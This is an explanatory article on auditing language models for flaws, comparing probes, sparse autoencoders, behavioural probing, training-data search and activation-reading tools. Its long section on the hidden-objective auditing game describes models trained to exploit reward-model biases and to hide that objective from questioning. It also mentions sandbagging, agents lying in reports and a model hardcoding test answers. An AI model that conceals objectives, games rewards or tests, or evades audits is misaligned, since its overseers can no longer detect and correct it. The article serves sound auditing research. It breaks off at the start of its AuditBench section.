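# Open-ended interpretability tools and targeted detectors for finding unfamiliar flaws in AI models

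## What is compared, and what counts as an unseen flaw

Open-ended interpretability tools and targeted detectors are two ways to find flaws in AI models, chiefly in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents. A flaw is an unwanted behaviour, objective or tendency of a trained model, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. Such behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text, not from explicit programming, and some of it surprises the people who ran the training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. Training on computer code with security holes made a model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Training on outdated bird names led another model to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Training on a dataset of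 business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which came to light after the model's release.

A targeted detector is a classifier or test for one named kind of flaw, such as deception or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour). An open-ended tool gives an investigator evidence about a model before anyone has specified a flaw. Researchers develop both on known flaws, but the practical worry is flaws they don't know about. An unseen flaw is one that played no part in training or tuning the tool. Few studies test both kinds of tool on the same unseen flaws, so comparing how well they generalise requires combining results from experiments with different models, flaws and scoring rules.

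### Testing a hypothesis and finding one

Sandbagging is a class of flaw in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous skills. An auditor who suspects it can collect examples of sandbagging and of honest effort, then train a classifier to tell them apart. An auditor who receives a new model and has no particular suspicion first needs to find a hypothesis to test.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the difference by whether a concept is a method's input or its output. Deciding whether a text mentions dogs starts with a concept, while finding out what makes people click on a headline produces one. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have named the right concept beforehand, though it may be familiar once found. For example, an auditor can fail to think of flattery even though it is a well-known flaw.

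Researchers draw nearly the same distinction in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts breaking a network into parts and then asking what each part does with starting from a human concept and searching the network for parts that match it. The paper notes that starting from a concept finds only what researchers were already looking for. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the standard evaluations that developers run on new models.

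In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted flaws and had an AI auditor investigate them. They observe that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis from many possibilities. A targeted detector with an excellent score may therefore be little help to an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular flaw, because someone had already supplied the right hypothesis before the detector was scored.

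### How a linear probe works

The simplest targeted detector is the linear probe. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation. Write h for one such activation. The probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the score grows as h lies further along it.

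Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect texts that show the flaw and texts that do not, and label them 1 and 0.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle.
3. Leave the model alone and adjust only w and b, so that the flawed examples score high and the clean ones low.
4. Choose a threshold on separate examples, and flag anything that scores above it.

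Most researchers use logistic regression for the third step. It converts the score into a probability with the function σ(score) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and the training penalises confident mistakes most. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses this form as its baseline probe for deception. Real activations have thousands of entries, but an invented example with three could have h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.2. The score is then 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the probability is about 0.65. The probe would flag this token at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

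A response has many tokens, so the designer must also decide how to combine their scores. Averaging can hide a brief lie in a long and otherwise honest answer, while taking the maximum lets one odd token trigger the detector. Setting the threshold is also a policy choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets it by weighing false alarms against misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless requests. Its probes detect users asking Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks, not flaws in the model, but detectors for model flaws work the same way and share the main weakness the paper reports. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the target was the same.

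Such failures occur partly because a probe measures correlation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, because activations have so many dimensions, a probe can easily use a direction that happens to separate the training examples but has no causal role in the behaviour. If all the lies in the training set came from role-play, the "deception probe" might partly detect role-play, and its training score would not reveal this.

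### What open-ended tools take in and give out

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, also works on activations, but its training needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of a very large number, and then tries to rebuild the original from them. In one common version, which Peng and colleagues set out, the two halves are

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc))

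ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, computes a value for every feature, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero (ReLU also sets any negative value to zero). The second line, the decoder, adds up the directions of the remaining features. Training adjusts the W matrices and the b constants to make the squared difference between ĥ and h small. There can be more features than entries in h, but only a few are nonzero for each activation. This reflects the idea that a single sentence involves only a few of the many concepts found in a large body of text.

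The features have no names. To label one, researchers show a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. To score the label, they have a model mark other texts for that concept and compare its marks with the feature's values. An investigator then receives a list of labels such as "economic inequality" or "climate change or global warming" instead of thousands of numbers.

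These labels are guesses, sometimes poor ones. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people interpreted the same direction in BERT, an older language model, very differently depending on which dataset the example texts came from. They also report that SAEs trained on raw web-style text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats did. An SAE, like a probe, can therefore miss a flaw that falls outside its training data.

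"Open-ended" describes a use of an SAE more than the SAE itself, because a researcher can also pick one feature and use it as a detector. In a test of this use that Peng and colleagues review, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. They argue that unreliable features hurt detection directly but do less harm in discovery, because an investigator can check a suggested concept against the data and then discard the feature. This argument holds for misleading features but not for missing ones, because a missing feature gives the investigator no concept to check.

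Behavioural probing is a black-box method, meaning that it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Linear probes, which are unrelated despite the name, and SAEs are white-box methods that use its internal activations. In behavioural probing, the investigator prompts the model in varied ways and reads the replies. Petri, a widely used program for this, has language models do the work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a typical run, in which an auditor model receives a short seed instruction stating what sort of audit to conduct, invents a scenario, and plays it out with the target model over as many as 30 turns. A judge model then scores the transcript. How open-ended this is depends on the seeds. Version 2.0 of Petri came with 181 of them, and Sheshadri and colleagues found the first version's default seeds rather narrow,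 with many scenarios about high-stakes sabotage.

Training-data search looks for the origin or signs of a flaw in the text a model learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's response and returns the training documents that contain long, distinctive stretches of it word for word. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the response. The method also requires the complete training data, which companies often keep private. An investigator can also read a dataset before training to predict how it will affect a model.

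Model diffing compares two models, often the same one before and after further training. In Kempf and colleagues' version, both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model notes how each pair of answers differs, a clustering program groups similar notes, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence of the form "Model A does X more". Researchers don't have to guess X in advance. This version misses any difference that never appears in the answers, though other versions compare activations instead.

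### Degrees of novelty

The most familiar kind of unseen flaw is a new instance of a known class. For example, a probe trained on one collection of lies may be applied to a different sort of lie, or to lies in longer conversations. The detector's designers had the right class of flaw in mind and lacked only these examples.

A greater step is to test a tool on a new class of flaw planted by a familiar training method. Much of the evidence on auditing tools comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test tools on them. Some of it comes from auditing games, in which investigators search for a flaw that others planted and kept secret, as teams did in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. AuditBench has 14 planted flaws, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted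 each flaw in two ways, by training on chats in which the model shows the flaw and by training on fictional documents about a model that has it. They tuned their tools on six of the flaws. The other eight were new classes for the tools, but the tuning had already included both planting methods. There is evidence that some planting methods leave marks of their own in a model, and a tool may respond to those marks rather than to the flaw, so that it seems to transfer to a new flaw.

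The least familiar flaws belong to classes that nobody had named. Before the experiment with bird names, for example, probably no test suite had an entry for models that behave as if they live in the nineteenth century. No one can deliberately build a targeted detector for such flaws, although a detector for something related might catch one by luck. An open-ended tool could find them, but its detection rate is hard to measure because that requires a count of all the flaws present. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring covers only the differences a method reports and cannot show whether it missed others. Reported detection rates therefore come almost entirely from new instances and from new planted classes.

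Whether a flaw counts as unseen also depends on the investigator. Many studies use an investigator agent, a language model that runs an audit with a given set of tools. The agent was probably trained on plenty of text about flattery and sandbagging, so a class of flaw can be new to the tool but well covered in the agent's training data.

### Transferring better and detecting more

A tool that transfers well loses little when it moves from familiar flaws to unseen ones. It may still find fewer flaws than a tool that loses a lot. Suppose a targeted detector catches a share a of familiar flaws and a share b of unseen ones, while an open-ended tool catches the same share g of both. Let s be the share of all flaws that are unseen. The targeted detector then catches

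(1 − s)a + sb

of everything, and the open-ended tool catches g. The two are equal when a − s(a − b) = g, which gives

s = (a − g)/(a − b)

Take some invented numbers: a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and g = 0.45. The break-even point is 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64.

| Share of flaws that are unseen | Targeted detector catches | Open-ended tool catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
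| 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

In this example the open-ended tool transfers perfectly, but it is still the worse choice until nearly two thirds of the flaws are unseen. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the formula would give 1.125, which is impossible for a share. The targeted detector would therefore find more flaws whatever the mixture, even though its detection rate falls by 0.4 from familiar to unseen flaws.

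Assuming a constant g overstates how well the open-ended tool handles unseen flaws, because researchers tune these tools on particular flaws too. If the tool caught 0.5 of familiar flaws and 0.35 of unseen ones, the break-even point would rise to about 0.73. The larger problem is that nobody knows s for real models. The same experimental results can therefore support spending on detectors if a developer believes the familiar list covers most of what goes wrong, or on open-ended search if the developer expects many unseen flaws.

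### Equal false alarms, equal effort and the reader

If the detector also flagged 20% of clean cases, the invented b of 0.2 would be no better than flagging cases at random. A detection rate is therefore informative only alongside a false-alarm rate, and a fair comparison tests methods at the same false-alarm rate.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a detection rate can depend on the threshold. It tested probes on records of AI agents doing everyday office and shopping tasks under pressure. One probe detects false claims in the agents' reports. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random flawed case above a random clean one, is 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. A rival tool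 with a 50% detection rate would look far better or far worse than this probe, depending on which threshold was reported.

Comparisons also need to account for the different units in which results are counted. Zhang and colleagues count catches per run and false alarms per turn, and the runs in their benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one in about 28% of clean 16-turn runs. An open-ended audit usually gives a verdict on a whole model. In AuditBench, the investigator agent ends with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches the planted flaw, with no penalty for wrong guesses. This scoring is sensible for comparing auditing tools, but comparing the agent with a probe would also require running the agent on clean models and counting how often it reports a flaw.

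Effort is also hard to compare. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent 25,000 tokens of its own writing per audit and ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so that no tool would win just because the agent searched longer with it. There is no obvious way to equate the effort of running a probe with that of an audit. A trained probe needs very little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. But training a probe requires someone to collect labelled examples first, which isn't possible for an unseen class of flaw.

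The result of an open-ended tool depends on who reads its output, because a list of features or a set of training examples needs much more interpretation than a probe's flag. Ye and colleagues gave ML researchers and a frontier language model the same 64 datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would bring out in a model trained on it. The researchers named a correct behaviour in 63% of trials and the language model in 86%. Chance was 50%, because many of the datasets brought out several behaviours. Part of the language model's lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which was correct for two thirds of the datasets. Under stricter scoring, which accepted only the behaviour each dataset was designed to produce, the language model still led by 57% to 21%, with chance at 12.5%.

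Even with the same reader, the briefing may matter. The full title of *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of Petri, states that an automated auditor's success in drawing out behaviour can be sensitive to the context it receives. A reader can also have the right evidence and not use it. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers straight into its code. The SAE returned features closely related to this flaw, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and did not test for this kind of cheating. The SAE therefore failed on this model if scored by the agent's final guesses, but succeeded if scored by whether its output pointed to the right area.

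## The hidden-objective auditing game and its later repeats

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an auditing game at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted a flaw in a version of the company's Claude Haiku 3.5 model, and four teams of researchers tried to find it without knowing what to look for. Other researchers have since recreated the flawed model from an openly available one, had AI agents investigate it, and tried new tools on it. These repeats use almost the same flaw, which makes the tools easier to compare but leaves open whether the results hold for other flaws.

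### What the teams had to find

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The planted flaw, reward-model sycophancy, is an extreme case of this. The model does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when this makes the answer worse.

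*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues planted the hidden objective. They trained the model on text that included made-up documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper, which supposedly lists 52 biases that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases in its answers and to hide that it was doing so.

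An auditor can succeed at two levels. The first is to find quirks, such as chocolate in a recipe for onion soup, though an auditor can collect a dozen of these without seeing what connects them. The second is to find the objective, by working out that the model has learned a list of reward-model errors and exploits them. The auditor can then guess at behaviour nobody has tested yet, including the missing medical advice.

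Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that not all the teams succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours. The original work included both black-box questioning and an interpretability audit with an SAE. The SAE had an unusual advantage in that its training text included the made-up documents, so it could form features for the idea the auditors were looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success on this task depended crucially on access to the training data.

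Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, since a different result from one team would change the rate by 25 percentage points. Teams also differ in skill, not just in tools. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

### A replication on an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same flaw in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and released the result for others to test tools on. They trained it in three stages:

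1. They trained the model to predict the text of the made-up documents, reusing the ones that Marks and colleagues had written. This stage, mid-training, imitates ordinary pretraining and contains no chats.
2. They trained it to exploit the biases with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. For each prompt they sampled six answers, four of them under instructions to maximise a reward model's score, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring.
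3. They trained it to conceal. Claude invented conversations designed to draw out a confession, and a further round of DPO favoured answers that hid the objective over answers that revealed it.

In the second stage, an answer's score is the number of biases it exploits. A soup recipe, for example, could exploit the chocolate bias and another that favours writing numbers with a decimal place. A recipe with chocolate and "2.0 onions" would score 2, and a recipe with neither would score 0.

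The replication also tested whether the model had learned an objective or just a collection of habits. Sheshadri and colleagues held out 5 of 51 biases from the second stage by discarding every example in which any of the 5 applied. (The bias missing from the 51 is probably the one against admitting to flaws in RLHF, which the third stage trains directly.) The model had been trained on documents describing the held-out biases, but not on examples of exploiting them. It still exploited them more often after the second stage, which 46 separate habits would not explain.

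This result depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone increased the practised biases but reduced the held-out ones to below their level after mid-training. The filter may have caused this drop by letting through answers in which a held-out bias could have appeared but didn't. Training on those answers would have taught the model to leave that bias out.

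There are also signs that the objective is weaker in Llama than in the original. In another test, the model read news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model whose objective is to please reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to them. During training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the Haiku model but only slightly in Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. A tool that does well on one of these models has therefore not necessarily detected quite the same flaw as a tool that does well on the other.

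### Getting the model to reveal itself

Before the third stage, the replicated model's hidden objective was easy to expose. When asked about its unusual habit of writing probabilities as odds, the model replied that reward models prefer this and mentioned the fictional Oxford study. After the third stage, such admissions fell to nearly zero across 100 automated conversations, even when the questioning program was given the list of biases or could write the opening words of the model's reply.

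Marks and colleagues had tried two less direct approaches, which Sheshadri and colleagues repeated. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, which may avoid the effects of its training on how an assistant should answer. In third person sampling, the model continues a text about an assistant. For example, the text might describe chocolate turning up in recipes and stop just before giving the root cause. On the original model, user persona sampling produced relevant information in 1.2% of samples and third person sampling in 11.4%. On the replication, both methods worked before the concealment training, but their rates were near zero after it.

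Even at a rate of 1.2%, an auditor who draws 100 independent samples has about a 70% chance of finding at least one hit, provided they read every sample and recognise the hit. The replication drew 100 samples per method, so at a true rate of 1.2% it would get no hits about 30% of the time. The two models may therefore not differ much under user persona sampling, but the drop for third person sampling is far too large to be luck.

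Neither approach resembled the conversations used to train the concealment, so the concealment carried over to methods outside that training. This is discouraging for behavioural probing, because a method that revealed a flaw in one model failed on a near copy. But the training hid only the explanation, and the chocolate and the decimal places were still visible in the answers.

### From a list of features to feature 30277

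Since questioning had failed, Sheshadri and colleagues looked inside the model with an SAE. The company Goodfire had trained this SAE on the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, using a public collection of chats. Unlike the SAE in the original audit, it had never processed the made-up documents.

They started with the assistant token, the marker after which the model begins its answer. At that point the model has read the question but written nothing, so active features may reflect how it is about to answer. They ran the model on every prompt p from the second training stage and added up each feature's activation at this token:

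S_j = Σ_p z_j(p)

Here z_j(p) is the activation of feature j on prompt p. They then looked at which words each of the 20 features with the highest totals responded to.

Feature 30277 became active where the model inserted a country's population in brackets, used an unnecessary decimal, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These behaviours have nothing in common except that they are all on the list of biases. The feature was also active on the made-up documents, in passages that mention the Oxford study and passages that describe the biases. The model had apparently learned to associate its own behaviours with the documents' descriptions of reward models.

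In the unmodified Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and to some text about machine learning. An automatic label based on ordinary text would therefore probably mention chemistry, which is one reason to doubt that an auditor would have recognised the feature's significance. The researchers also knew the list of biases, so they could recognise films, voting and decimals as a pattern, and they had the training prompts, which were full of opportunities to exploit the biases. An auditor who had the documents could have noticed that the feature responded to them, but could also have read them without using the feature at all.

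The ranking is crude because it includes no comparison with the unmodified model, so a feature that is strongly active at the start of any answer can also reach the top 20. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game with the feature and are unsure whether it would have helped a team. They take the result as a sign that SAEs might be useful even when they aren't trained on the flawed model's own data. Kocher and colleagues compared the flawed model's output probabilities with those of the unmodified Llama and found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

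### AI agents as auditors

The investigator agent that Bricken and colleagues built can chat with the original model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one run on a planted quirk, the agent suspected from interpretability evidence that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. On the hidden-objective game, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Its main weakness was holding on to its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

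Pooling many agents raised the success rate from 13% to 42%, a large gain but smaller than independent attempts might produce. If each agent had a 13% chance of success and their successes were independent, at least one of four agents would succeed in 43% of cases (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten in 75%. The 42% result therefore suggests either that the agents tended to make the same mistakes or that the right answer sometimes got lost among the wrong ones. Both problems matter more to an auditor than the cost of running another agent.

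Bricken and colleagues used this game while developing the agent, although they took precautions against overfitting. The flaw was new to each agent at the start of a run, but the people who designed the tools and prompts already knew about it. The 42% may therefore be too optimistic for a flaw the designers had not seen.

Two other agents in the project give a rough idea of how much it helps to know which flaw to look for. One receives a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it, in effect building a targeted detector that uses only a model's outputs. Its tests distinguished models with and without the planted behaviour in 88% of runs. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model without looking for a particular behaviour. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to pick them out from many suspicious transcripts. The behaviours and scoring differ,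 so the two results aren't directly comparable. The first agent also never had to think of the behaviour itself, which was the hard part of the hidden-objective game.

Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning that game. The two methods may be more alike than they look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model but failed with one whose training text lacked the made-up documents. They worry that the first SAE is a complicated way of searching the training data. An auditor who has that data can search it directly.

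### Searching the training data

Keyword search returns the documents that contain particular words. Semantic search also finds documents that express an idea in other words. A neural network turns each document into a list of numbers, d, and does the same for the investigator's query, q. The program then returns the documents with the highest similarity, commonly computed as

similarity = q·d / (|q||d|)

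The dot means the same as in a linear probe, and the bars mean length. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A search for "mistakes in how AI answers are graded" could then return a document on reward-model bias that uses none of those words.

Unlike training a probe, searching the collection requires no labelled examples of the flaw. The same collection works for flattery, political bias or flaws nobody has thought of yet, and changing the target takes only a new query.

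When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-objective auditing game with new agents, search worked extremely well for those given only the pretraining text, which contained the made-up documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could also search the data from later stages of training did worse. They seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from those stages, so they mostly looked there.

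More data made the search harder because an agent could find the answer easily only if it looked in the right place. Even the successful query depended partly on background knowledge. An agent that knows how companies train chatbots can think of searching for "reward model" without any evidence from the model it is auditing. It would have a harder time with a flaw that has no familiar terms to search for.

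Some methods depend less on a good query. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a language model read each document and uses an SAE to record the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in it. This gives every document a list of concept scores, which an investigator can use to search, sort or cluster the documents. The method matched or beat the alternatives at finding documents with a given property. The investigator still has to pick the property, though clustering can suggest some. OLMoTrace needs no query beyond the model's answer, but it relies on long word-for-word matches, and a soup recipe with chocolate probably shares few of those with an academic discussion of reward models.

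Search is impossible where a company keeps its training data private. It may also fail with full access, because a dataset can cause a flaw without describing it. In the experiment with outdated bird names, the model learned to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century without needing explicit instructions in any document. The hidden-objective game is close to the easiest case for search, since its training documents describe the flaw in plain English.

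### Turning activations into words

Researchers have developed two tools that may help when the data are unavailable. Both use a language model to translate activations into text, so the investigator does not have to interpret a list of features.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the target model to answer questions about activations. An investigator runs the suspect model on a prompt and saves its activations, then writes a question for the oracle with a placeholder token for each one. Inside the oracle, after its second layer, a program adds the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

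h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the added vector as long as h, so the method works for activations of different strengths. The oracle then answers the question in ordinary language.

The oracle is trained on three kinds of exercise. It answers questions about hidden instructions that another copy of the model is following, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. It also answers yes-or-no questions about texts, and it predicts the words that came just before or after the activations it receives. None of the training activations come from a model with a planted secret, so finding such secrets is a new kind of problem for the oracle.

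Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on several planted secrets. In one set of 20 models, each model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. The gap was smaller on a model that follows coded instructions hidden in its prompts, where the oracle scored 59% and the white-box method 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. A harder test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people. Given only activations from a prompt with a person's name, the oracles answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

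How open-ended an oracle is depends on the question. For each secret-keeping task, the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on separate prompts. Asking for a secret word assumes that there is one. Oracles can also take open questions, such as "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" With this question, they identified the subject of a model's harmful fine-tuning about as well as an existing model-diffing method did. However, their answers are often wrong and show no sign of doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by 10%, and that an oracle can invent an answer based on a cue in the question.

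Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't take a question. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short description, z. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to produce the original activation from it. If ĥ is its attempt, training reduces

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

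The idea is close to that of an SAE, but with a paragraph of text in the middle instead of a list of active features. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. Success is usually expressed as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

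The loss doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. To start them off with normal language, the researchers first trained both on summaries that Claude had written, and they penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its starting point. They checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

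The descriptions still contain many false statements. An NLA given a passage on Korean history may name a source that isn't in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. NLAs also take a lot of compute, since each activation requires about 500 tokens of text. An investigator can practically use them on selected parts of a long transcript but not all of it.

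### The game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of the original Haiku model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the investigations, using different combinations of conversation, training-data search, an SAE and an NLA. They picked Sonnet 4.6 because it was unfamiliar with the paper about the original game. They trained the SAE and the NLA on generic text that didn't include the made-up documents. To win, the agent had to do more than list the model's quirks. It had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

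| Data the agent could search | Without an SAE or NLA | Effect of adding an SAE | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | No reliable gain | Agents can find the objective |
| Pretraining text only | Search works well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| All training data | Worse than with pretraining text only | No reliable gain | Higher success rate |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to show a quirk, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then ran the NLA over the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. These mentions were most common at the assistant token, where the replication had also looked for SAE features. The SAE had features for single biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, which the agent could already see in the answer, but it had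 none for the general idea that connects the biases.

The NLA helped agents explain the quirks they had found, but it didn't help them find significantly more. When agents had only the pretraining text to search, the NLA almost distracted them from a query that would have solved the case directly.

The choice of layer was one of several that made this test easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor facing an unseen flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose and might need to train several NLAs.

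In the "without training data" condition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still created the NLA from copies of the flawed model, which had been trained on the made-up documents. This is legitimate, since a company could do the same with its own model. But the NLA was probably drawing on those documents, and its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. If no training document describes a flaw, the model may not have learned a phrase that identifies it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from activation-reading tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

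The scoring may also have favoured NLAs slightly. The researchers based their grading rules on those of Bricken and colleagues but added credit for using the model's internals to show its awareness, which the earlier rules had undervalued. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the automatic grader agreed with them. Because the auditor and the rules were different, the success rates can't be compared with the earlier 13% and 42%. The comparison between agents with and without an NLA is more reliable, because everything else was the same.

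### A trained reviewer on the same flaw

The tools so far are open-ended or nearly so. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tested something closer to a targeted detector on the replicated Llama model. They fine-tuned a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers a user, so the weights can't affect the answer. A program then switches them on and adds an instruction to review the answer for a certain type of problem, and the model writes a review that ends in pass or fail.

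The training examples cover 11 topics, including flattery, invented statistics and attempts to gain influence. For one version of the reviewer, Dietz and colleagues removed the four topics related to the planted flaw: reward hacking, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and sycophancy. This made the whole class of flaw new to the reviewer, except for anything the underlying model already knew about it. They tested this version on equal numbers of answers that did and did not exploit the biases.

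| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model without the extra training | 0% | 100% |
| Unmodified Llama | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Trained reviewer, examples from the unmodified Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Trained reviewer, related topics removed | 96.3% | 95.6% |

Removing the related topics barely lowered performance, which is strong transfer to an unseen class. Many of the reviews name the fictional bias at work, which a reader couldn't have learned from the answers alone. One explains that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". This suggests that the transfer comes from the flawed model's knowledge of its bias. The unmodified Llama caught nearly half of the cases from visible oddities alone, so the trained reviewer's advantage is the remaining 50 percentage points. That advantage could come partly from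 practice at reviewing and partly from the flawed model's knowledge, and these two rows of the table are not enough to separate the two.

Dietz and colleagues tried two to four wordings of the instruction for each version, reported the best one, and trained each version only once. Details of the method mattered more than the choice of topics. When the extra weights stayed off while the model reread its own answer, which reduces the compute needed for review, the version without the related topics still caught 96.6% of exploiting answers but wrongly flagged 22% of clean ones.

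The best version has a false-alarm rate of about 4% in a test where half of the answers are flawed. If only 1% of a model's answers were flawed, fewer than one flag in five would be correct at that rate. This matters less for judging a whole model, since an auditor can read a handful of flagged reviews and check whether they point to the same flaw.

On this flaw, a trained reviewer connected individual quirks to reward models without any training on that class of flaw, which SAEs had not done without the made-up documents. But the reviewer had advantages that an ordinary probe lacks: it learned from seven kinds of problem instead of one, it explains its verdicts in words, and it is built from the flawed model itself. It also had an easier task than the agents, because it judged one answer at a time, and half of those answers came from situations in which the model was exploiting a bias.

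## AuditBench: thirteen tool configurations on fifty-six models

The hidden-objective game tested tools on a single flaw. AuditBench tests tools on 14 flaws, each planted in four versions of one language model, and gives an AI investigator a different tool in each configuration. None of the tools is a classifier trained to recognise one particular flaw, so the benchmark shows how well open-ended tools work on a range of flaws, but not whether a targeted detector would do better.

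Sheshadri and colleagues published their first results in March 2026. They later found a mistake in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The correction changed the figures slightly. The investigator's success rate with only plain chat, for example, fell from about 37% to 35.5%.

### Fourteen flaws, four versions of each

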